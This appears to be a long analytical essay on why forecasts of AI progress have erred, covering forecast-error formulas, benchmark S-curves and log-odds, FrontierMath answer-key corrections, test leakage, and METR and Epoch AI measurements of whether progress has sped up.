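Farmer and Lafond assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. Their forecasting rule takes the average yearly change over the last m years and continues it for τ years. If the underlying trend stays the same, the errors average zero and their variance is

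K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, measured as a standard deviation. The τ inside the brackets is there because shocks accumulate over the years. The τ²/m is there because m years of data give only a rough estimate of the trend, and a mistake in the rate grows with every year of the forecast.

To test the formula, they forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, from each point in the past, using only the previous five yearly changes. This gave more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula implies, but the squared errors were on average about twice as large as it implies, because a year of fast improvement tends to follow another. Allowing for that correlation brought the formula into line with the data.

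The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, the technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast, the opposite of the pattern in AI. Some of the technologies had trend breaks, but these were not frequent or large enough to stop extrapolation from working.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of price changes, with prices falling about 10% a year and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.15 in natural log units. The forecast from 2013 to 2030 covers 17 years, so the variance of its error is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58, and the standard deviation is 0.76. Correcting for correlation between yearly shocks raises the standard deviation to 1.03. The price is forecast to fall from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about $0.15 in 2030, and one standard deviation either side gives a range of $0.05 to $0.42. There is about a 5% chance that the price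 will not have fallen by 2030.

The formula also shows how a steady trend can produce a run of underestimates. With five years of data and a forecast five years ahead, τ and τ²/m are both 5, so uncertainty about the rate matters as much as all the future shocks combined. If those five years were unusually slow, everyone who estimates the trend from them will forecast too low until better data arrive. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also progressed more erratically, so large errors are more likely for something that improves as fast as AI.

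The choice of technologies to compare with AI can also mislead. Solar attracts attention because it beat expectations. Forecasters were too optimistic about nuclear power in the United States, underestimating its cost by a factor of about three for several decades. Even if forecasters have no bias across all technologies, their forecasts will look too pessimistic for the technologies that improved fastest.

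### From students and solar panels to AI forecasters

Participants in Wagenaar's experiments had 20 to 30 seconds for each problem, and in at least one experiment they were told not to use formal mathematics. Forecasters in an AI tournament can look up the doubling time and use a spreadsheet. The laboratory growth rates were fairly realistic, though. The numbers in the 1978 experiment grew 2.7-fold to 5-fold a year, and AI time horizons have grown threefold to tenfold a year.

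Forecasters who work with such tools do much better than the students. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the time horizon used about 70% of the recent growth rate, compared with the students' 20%. People have also done well compared with formal models in forecasting epidemics. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three studies of influenza and COVID-19 in which human forecasters tended to predict cases better than the models did, but were worse at predicting COVID-19 deaths.

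Exponential growth bias cannot explain the largest miss, Hypermind's forecast for the MATH benchmark, because forecasters had no steep trend to extrapolate in August 2021.

Of the LEAP panel's April 2026 time-horizon forecasts, the one for reaching eight hours looks more like the laboratory error of extending exponential growth in a straight line. If the record of 1.5 hours had been doubling every four months, it would have been 0.75 hours four months earlier, a gain of 0.19 hours a month. A straight line at that pace reaches eight hours in early 2029, while the older seven-month doubling time reaches it in September 2027. The experts' date of 2030 is later than both and so closer to the straight line, but the superforecasters' date of 2028 lies between the two. For the end of 2026, the straight line gives only 3.1 hours, and the seven-month doubling time is closer to both groups' forecasts.

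AI also differs from the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample in investment. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolation by date with a rule that links cost to total production so far. The errors of the two rules usually had the same direction and a similar size, as expected when production grows at a steady exponential rate. Production did roughly that for most technologies in these data.

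If investment speeds up, the rule based on production predicts faster progress, while extrapolation by date continues the old rate and comes out too low. Few of the technologies in the sample attracted investment that grew as fast as AI's. Someone who read the past trend in AI correctly and continued it could therefore have underestimated progress, and could overestimate it once spending slows. To call that underestimate a bias, one would have to show that forecasters could have foreseen the extra spending.

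## How benchmark scores rise and saturate

The number series in Wagenaar's experiments grew exponentially, with no upper limit. A benchmark score also grows roughly exponentially while it is low, but it must flatten before it reaches 100%, so forecasters can underestimate scores at first and overestimate them later even when progress is steady.

### Ability, difficulty and log-odds

The S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks comes from item-response theory, which exam designers use to separate how able a test-taker is from how hard the questions are. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies it to the individual questions of several mathematics benchmarks. The ability scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving one question a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. For a score P, the function can be rearranged as

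ln(P / (1 − P)) = α(ability − difficulty),

where α is again the steepness of the curve. The left side is the log-odds of the score. If ability rises at a constant rate, the log-odds do too, while the percentage creeps up, climbs fast and flattens. The number of percentage points that a small step in ability adds is proportional to P(1 − P), which is about 0.02 at a score of 2%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.06 at 94%. The same progress therefore adds about 13 times as many points in the middle of the scale as it does at 2%.

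Suppose a benchmark starts at 2% and its log-odds rise by exactly 0.75 each quarter.

| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 29% | 46% | 65% | 80% | 89% | 95% |

A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first two scores predicts 12% for quarter 5, when the score is 46%. A forecaster at quarter 5 who assumes the latest gain will repeat every quarter predicts 114% for quarter 9, when the score is 95%. While the score is low, it roughly doubles each quarter, so people who underestimate exponential growth will underestimate it too. Todd's rule that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big as one from 10% to 20% works for the same reason, but only for low scores. A rise from 40% to 80% is more than twice as large as either in log-odds.

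Real benchmarks don't follow the formula exactly. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone earns 25%, and mistakes in the answer key keep even a perfect model below 100%. To allow for both, Epoch AI rescales scores on one of its benchmarks before fitting the curve:

adjusted score = (score − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate).

The choice of ceiling can change the apparent rate of progress a great deal, as the history of FrontierMath shows.

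### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in late 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems. Scores have since risen through almost the whole S-curve.

| Date | Best score | Log-odds | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 2% | −3.9 | Epoch AI, original problems |
| December 2024 | 24% | −1.2 | OpenAI's own test of o3 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.4 | Epoch AI, original problems |
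| September 2026 | 94% | +2.8 | Corrected problems |

These scores come from different tests, but at face value the log-odds rose by 0.8 in the year after o3 and by 3.1 in the next nine months, about five times as fast per month. The S-curve cannot explain that difference, because log-odds already allow for the curve's shape.

OpenAI's o3 figure is the hardest to compare with the rest. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have run the model with better supporting software or more computing power than Epoch AI did, or used a different set of 180 problems, not the 290 in later tests. Epoch AI's own figure of at most 18.7% is for the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025.

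In November 2025 Epoch AI also let models read and write ten times as much text per problem, up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 25% to 29% with a larger limit.

Errors in the problems mattered much more. At launch, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of problems had errors. A May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The scores in the table are for Tiers 1–3, the main set of 300 problems, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 123 of these 300 problems and removed five, so about 43% had been faulty. Several models had solved one public sample problem as written, but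 their answer did not count because the problem's wording contained a mistake.

If no model could score on a faulty problem, the ceiling of the original Tiers 1–3 was about 57%, and the record of 40.7% at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 71% of the sound problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* reports a directly measured score close to that estimate, 67% on the corrected problems, for the model of that name, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Applying the same ceiling to the earlier scores raises them too, which changes the history of progress on the benchmark.

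| Model | Score on sound problems | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in late 2024 | about 3.5% (estimate) | −3.3 |
| o3, April 2025 | about 33% (estimate) | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 67% | +0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 87% | +1.9 |
| Best model in September 2026 | 94% | +2.8 |

The log-odds rose by about 2.2 a year between April and December 2025 and about 2.7 a year in the following nine months, so on this scale progress sped up by about 25%, not fivefold. The speed-up may have been somewhat larger, because o3 took the test under the old token limit. If the new limit had helped o3 as much as it helped GPT-5, the earlier rate would be about 1.8 a year and the speed-up about 50%.

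Measured in log-odds, progress was fastest in the roughly five months before April 2025, when the first reasoning models arrived and the log-odds rose by about 2.6. The starting score of 2% is uncertain because it represents only a handful of the few hundred problems, and because Epoch AI used different software for its first tests. Even if the true starting score had been twice as high, the rise would still have been much faster than any since. Steady progress along an S-curve, together with the corrections, therefore explains most of the apparent leap in 2026 but not the jump around the start of 2025.

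The errors also changed how accurate some forecasts look. The AI Digest survey's median of 40% for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on the faulty problems, but would have been at least 27 points too low on the corrected ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI projected that the score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. A score of 70% was probably impossible on the original problems, but Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the corrected ones in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

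Epoch AI itself had mistaken some of the errors in the problems for a limit on what AI could do. In October 2025, it found that models had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. It guessed that the same models would stay below 70% however many times they tried, which left about 20% that they couldn't solve after allowing for errors in 10% of the problems. If nearly all of the 165 were free of errors, the models had already solved almost every error-free problem at least once.

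### How long benchmarks last

The time a benchmark takes to saturate may also indicate how fast AI is improving. The table shows the time from each benchmark's release until the best score passed 90%, a rough marker of saturation. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions from specialists in many fields.

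| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Passed 90% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 44% | Around the end of 2023 | About 3 years |
| MATH | 2021 | 7% | 2024 | About 3 years |
| GPQA | Late 2023 | 39% | Late 2025 | About 2 years |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Late 2024 | Under 2% | Summer 2026 | Under 2 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | Under 10% | Not by September 2026 | More than 1½ years |

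The benchmarks' lifespans have shortened from about three years to about two. FrontierMath also started much lower than MMLU or GPQA, so the best models had further to climb on it. Faster progress is the obvious explanation for the shorter lifespans, but other explanations are possible.

One alternative is that some benchmarks have steeper curves than others. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is a set of 43 research-level problems that Epoch AI added in 2025. Between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the score rose from 67% to 87% on Tiers 1–3 and from 32% to 88% on Tier 4. In log-odds, the gain on Tier 4 was more than twice as large (2.7 compared with 1.2), although both tests compared the same two models. Chance is part of the reason, because only 41 of the Tier 4 problems count towards the score. But Tiers 1–3 also mix easier and harder problems, so scores on them rise gradually.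 When the problems are all about equally hard, a model that can solve one can soon solve most of them. A newer benchmark of uniformly hard questions would therefore saturate sooner than an older, mixed one at the same rate of progress.

Log-odds also become unreliable close to saturation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 problems, which gives log-odds of 3.7. Solving one fewer problem would lower the log-odds to 3.0, and solving one more would make them infinite.

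How long a benchmark lasts before saturating also depends on when it was released. Reasoning models suddenly raised scores around the end of 2024, which shortened the useful life of every benchmark that was still unsaturated. GPQA and FrontierMath have been in use mostly since then, while MMLU had already saturated. More companies also now release strong models, and more often, so somebody records a new best score soon after it becomes possible. In 2021 a score could lag months behind what the technology allowed just because nobody had trained a suitable model, as with MATH before Minerva.

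Five benchmarks are also too few to establish a trend, and these are famous partly because models came to score highly on them. That took about six years for ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019. Humanity's Last Exam came out only a few months after FrontierMath, but the best score on it in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison was 65%, by Claude Fable 5.1. That model could use tools, unlike the models in the first results from early 2025, so comparing the scores overstates the gain. Progress seems to have been slower on very hard questions that need specialist knowledge than on hard mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

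### Choosing benchmarks and questions

People design new benchmarks to be hard for current AI models. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models answered correctly in testing. Scores on benchmarks made this way start near zero and can only go up.

Part of the first rise can happen without any progress. Suppose a builder writes 1,000 questions, and a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 500 correctly and no chance on the others. The builder tries every question on the model once and keeps the ones it gets wrong. That leaves about 700 questions, including 200 that the model had a 60% chance of answering. Its score on the finished benchmark is therefore 0%, but if it takes the benchmark again, it will get about 120 questions right, or 17%. A forecaster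 who treats the first score as a measure of ability will underestimate the next model's score, however slowly AI is improving.

Once a benchmark attracts attention, AI companies work on it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first in its announcements of new models, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Companies find it easiest to improve on tasks whose answers a computer can check, because they can use the check as a reward in training. Forecasting questions mostly concern the same kind of benchmark, since an organiser needs a clear score to settle them. Forecasters who assume that these benchmarks will rise only as fast as AI in general will therefore tend to guess too low. They can partly avoid this error, because they can see which benchmarks companies advertise. However, the respondents who expected SWE-bench Verified to saturate because companies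 target it guessed too high, so targeting does not guarantee fast progress.

FrontierMath has unusually close ties to OpenAI, which commissioned 300 of its problems. OpenAI can see the statements and solutions of all but 50 of these, which Epoch AI holds out, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Questions that leak into a model's training data can raise its score without improving its ability. If that had happened with FrontierMath, OpenAI's models should do worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has not seen.

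The comparisons do not clearly show leakage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those held out. Leakage would produce a gap in this direction, but with only about 50 problems held out, chance could easily produce it too. On Tier 4, the model did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them compared with 25% of the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, solving 10 of 20 compared with 5 of the 28 that OpenAI can see (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). Heavy leakage is therefore unlikely, though tests this small could miss an advantage of several points.

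Leakage is a greater concern in cybersecurity. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and material about old flaws is easy to find online. OpenAI worried that its models had seen that material, so it built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39% on the new one. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. But a forecaster who correctly judged how well these models could attack unfamiliar software could still have greatly underestimated their scores on the original benchmark.

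When a forecasting question asks for the best score by any model, as with LiveCodeBench Pro, good luck can raise the result. Companies also choose which result to report. For example, OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra are the highest across several settings for how long the model reasons. This effect is small on a benchmark as large as FrontierMath, where the best of five equally good runs would beat the average run by about three points at most. It is larger if a problem counts as solved when any of several attempts succeeds. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath problems in one run, but 46% at least once in 32 runs. A forecaster who assumes one rule when the administrators apply the other could be off by 17 points.

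Occasionally one release takes a benchmark from far below its maximum to saturation. On ARC-AGI-3, a series of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the best earlier score in OpenAI's table was 30.2%, by Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI changed two settings in the software around its model for this test. It says the new settings better match real use. Any forecast of a middling score for September 2026 would have been wrong, whether or not the average forecast was sound.

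Finally, surprises attract more attention than accurate forecasts. If 100 forecasters each give a perfectly calibrated 90% interval, about five outcomes will land above the intervals and five below. A score far above its interval makes news, while one that rose less than expected usually doesn't. It is hard to say how much this distorts the overall record, but it cannot affect tournaments and surveys that report every question, so they are better evidence than collections of memorable misses.

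### Measures without a ceiling

Forecasts of quantities with no maximum often did no better than forecasts of benchmark scores, which suggests that the shape of the score curve is not the main reason for underestimates. The AI Digest respondents were nearly right about FrontierMath but predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue. Even *AI 2027*, which was too fast on most of its measures, forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. METR's time horizon has no built-in maximum either, and in April 2026 most LEAP panellists underestimated how much it would rise over the following months.

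Wrong answer keys and leaked test questions can distort benchmark scores but not revenue. Revenue grows exponentially, so a forecaster who thinks in dollars gained per year will guess too low, just as one who thinks in percentage points does at the bottom of an S-curve. But many of the AI Digest respondents thought in multiples and still expected too little growth, so changing the scale would not have corrected their forecasts.

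The choice of measure could still matter. Revenue and time horizons attract forecasting questions because they are growing fast, and companies train their models on the kind of software tasks used to measure time horizons. People also overestimated some quantities without a ceiling, such as the number of machine-learning papers in the Metaculus tournament and public concern about AI in the AI Digest survey. The S-curve still doesn't explain the underestimates of revenue and time horizons, but either forecasters who lean low or a rise in the growth rate would.

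## Direct measurements of the rate of progress

If AI progress sped up, AI systems' results should show it, whatever anyone had predicted. Epoch AI and METR have tracked those results for several years, and both find that progress has been faster since 2024. The size and cause of the speed-up are still in dispute.

### The break in Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the S-curve method of Ho and colleagues to many benchmarks at once, so Epoch AI can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

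To look for a trend break, Epoch AI scored 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 scores that raised the record. It fitted a straight line and a line with one bend to those scores. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the one that fit best, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has two more parameters, so Epoch AI compared the lines on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both, and on the stricter one the data were 5.7 times as probable with the bend as without it. When Epoch AI refitted both lines to 2,000 random samples from the data, the bent line scored better in about 80% of the samples on the stricter criterion and 90% on the other. Similar resampling gave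 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

The early data are the weak point, because only six of the 17 records come from before the bend, and four of those fall within 14 weeks in the winter of 2021–22. Few benchmarks from that time are still in use, so the early scores are very uncertain. DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, has a score of 104 with an interval from 82 to 110, while the interval for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, is 152 to 158. Gopher's interval also extends much further below its score than above it. If the early models were weaker than their estimated scores, progress before 2024 was faster than 8.3 points a year and the speed-up was smaller than estimated.

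Epoch AI says that excluding models from before 2023 does not change its conclusions much, but doing so leaves only two record scores before the break, those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. These scores are less than one point apart, although Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus almost a year after GPT-4. Part of the break is therefore the end of a period in which the record barely rose. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, but this is weak confirmation because the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of their method.

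A more basic objection is that nobody knows whether each point on such an index represents the same amount of improvement. According to *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, benchmark data can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, and showing acceleration requires knowing how much. If a point near 145 represented half as much real improvement as a point near 120, the ECI's break would mostly vanish. The index itself can't rule this out, so a measure in familiar units would help.

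### METR's time horizons

METR uses human working time as its unit. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. These people know little about the projects behind the tasks, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

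chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/k), which is a quarter of h when k is 1. The curve is an average over varied tasks. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and METR found that it always solved a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours and always failed another third.

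METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 onward. An exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A hyperbola would have meant that doubling was getting faster. In January 2026 METR revised its task set, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models.

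| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the 196-day figure for the revised tasks relies on their original estimates. Both columns show faster doubling the later the period starts, as one would expect if progress sped up. But a later start also leaves fewer models to estimate the rate from. METR gives no uncertainty interval for the rates since 2024, and used only 11 record-setting models in the whole revised series.

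The speed-up was not obvious while it was happening. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at 135 days that year, 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. Greenblatt had earlier seen a good case for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but not much. A forecast of dramatic acceleration would have been too high at that point.

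### How much the tasks matter

The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR had also changed the software that runs its tests, but a separate comparison showed that this accounted for a small share of the difference and that most of it came from the tasks. METR had no strict rule for choosing the tasks, and thinks that the new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2023 therefore fell by a fifth, although the models themselves had not changed. The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211.

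The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

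Doubling times are more stable because they depend only on ratios. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. But an error that affects only the long tasks does change the doubling time. If the estimates for the longest tasks are 50% too high, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would be about eight hours, not the roughly 12 that METR estimated. Its predecessor, from two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours, so the doubling time between the two would be nearly four months instead of two. A related possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

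A tenfold increase in the horizon may also represent different amounts of progress depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, but above 30 minutes they were. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

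This correction probably makes the speed-up larger. By METR's original figures, the best horizon rose from about five minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, doubling about every eight months. It then rose to nearly five hours by November 2025, doubling every four months. If Fithian is right, the later, faster growth was also over the harder range of horizons.

By May 2026 METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models, and METR had published no time horizon for several new ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked the models to design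 new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Because these tasks are new, they show where AI is weak today but not whether its judgement has been improving faster or slower than before.

### Eight curves on four measures

Finding a bend in one index leaves open whether some other shape would describe the data better. In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader test, which judged curves by how well they predicted results that had not been used to fit them. It covered four measures:

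- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from individual questions on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath;
- a similar index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The curves differ in how the rate of progress changes over time. In the formulas, y is the measure, t is time in years and the other letters are fitted parameters.

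| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant for each kind of model, with room for a jump between them |
| Bent line | Straight, or with one bend if the data favour it | Constant, or changes once |
| Logarithmic | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
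| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as the date t₀ approaches |

The time horizon is on a log scale here, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, and an exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

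Epoch AI scored the curves by how well they forecast later results. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the results up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error over the following six months. It then added the next result, refitted and measured again, repeating this to the end of the data. A curve that fits noise in past results predicts later ones badly, so this scoring does not favor a curve just for being more flexible. Epoch AI chose the six-month period in advance. It also repeated the scoring with single results left out, to check whether the best-scoring curve depended on one AI model.

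If companies release models more often than they used to, counting only record-setting models can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, one of which draws a line between successive records and scores the curves day by day. Its main conclusions were the same each time.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML. On those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started above the trend for other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Some steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The choice of curve affects forecasts, because separate lines imply that progress will continue at the new rate, while an exponential implies that it will keep speeding up.

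The study also relied on hindsight. OpenAI did not release the first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024, so nobody forecasting that summer could have drawn a separate trend line for reasoning models. Forecasters who extended the old trend at that time and guessed too low were therefore not biased.

### The exception

WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line gave the best predictions of WeirdML results. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not recently trained models for such restricted conditions. It also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a break in the trend.

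*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis by the benchmark's creator, applied METR's method to the same benchmark. The best time horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). The creator saw no bend in the trend in 2024. The doubling time falls between METR's older estimate of seven months and its newer estimate of four.

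Nobody had timed people on these problems, so the creator asked four language models to estimate how long a typical researcher would need. Their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator's own guesses for three of the 17 tasks were three to eight times lower than the models' estimates. Adjusting all the times to match those guesses lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. The horizons also changed with the score required for success, which should not happen if human time is a good measure of how hard a task is for AI.

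The individual figures contain something like a jump. The WeirdML horizon doubled about every five months in the year before June 2024, then more than tripled in the three months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Over the next 17 months it doubled about every six and a half months. This is weak evidence, because there are only ten models and the human times are rough, but it suggests that reasoning models raised the level on WeirdML once without making later progress faster.

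WeirdML is therefore evidence that AI did not start improving faster at everything in 2024. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

### Reasoning models, or something that came with them

The usual explanation for the 2024 break is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced the reasoning models. The dates fit only loosely. Epoch AI's estimated bend in the ECI is in April 2024, with a 90% interval ending in August, and o1-preview came out in September. But Epoch AI fitted a bent line with no jumps, so if scores jumped that autumn, the fitted bend would come too early. When Epoch AI fitted a bent line to METR's horizons, the bend came in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%.

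Within a few months, companies also used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power for each answer, and trained them to write out long chains of reasoning, so the date of the break cannot show which change mattered most.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that the length of task AI models can complete without written reasoning has doubled about every 373 days, and was only about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The interval for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days, so progress without written reasoning may have been about as fast as METR's old trend or much slower, but it was almost certainly slower than METR's rate since 2024. The comparison is imperfect because Redwood Research used mostly short questions, while METR's tasks involve long work with tools.

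If reinforcement learning caused the break, the faster rate may not last, because spending on it cannot keep growing so quickly. The ECI provides some evidence of a slowdown. According to the *AI 2027* team's figure for August 2026, the record had risen about seven points in nine months, whereas the rate since 2024 would have added nearly 12. This shortfall could be chance, because a single model's score is uncertain by several points.

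### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

The opposite prediction is that progress will get even faster because AI now does part of the research. METR examined this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

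The public evidence is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models the company has not released. METR compared AECI's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. This baseline period follows the 2024 break, when growth sped up, so a doubling of the rate would be in addition to that speed-up.

The estimate depends heavily on the data and the method. In forum comments, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the data are also fit well by a jump at Claude Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier ones, followed by a smaller change of slope. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's previous estimate, which did not include its newest internal models, was about 1.7.

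| Data and method | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's previous estimate | about 1.7 times |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |

METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower for all developers together. Anthropic may have understated its models' earlier scores, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In the first case, part of the speed-up is only a correction of old figures.

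Mowshowitz writes that, on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept its old rate. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain because they lie above the trend line it implies. dprkay's version can still hold because it also allows the slope to change.

METR credits AI with most of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, which weakens the view that the recent rise came from spending. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up in the next year. Outsiders cannot check the finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

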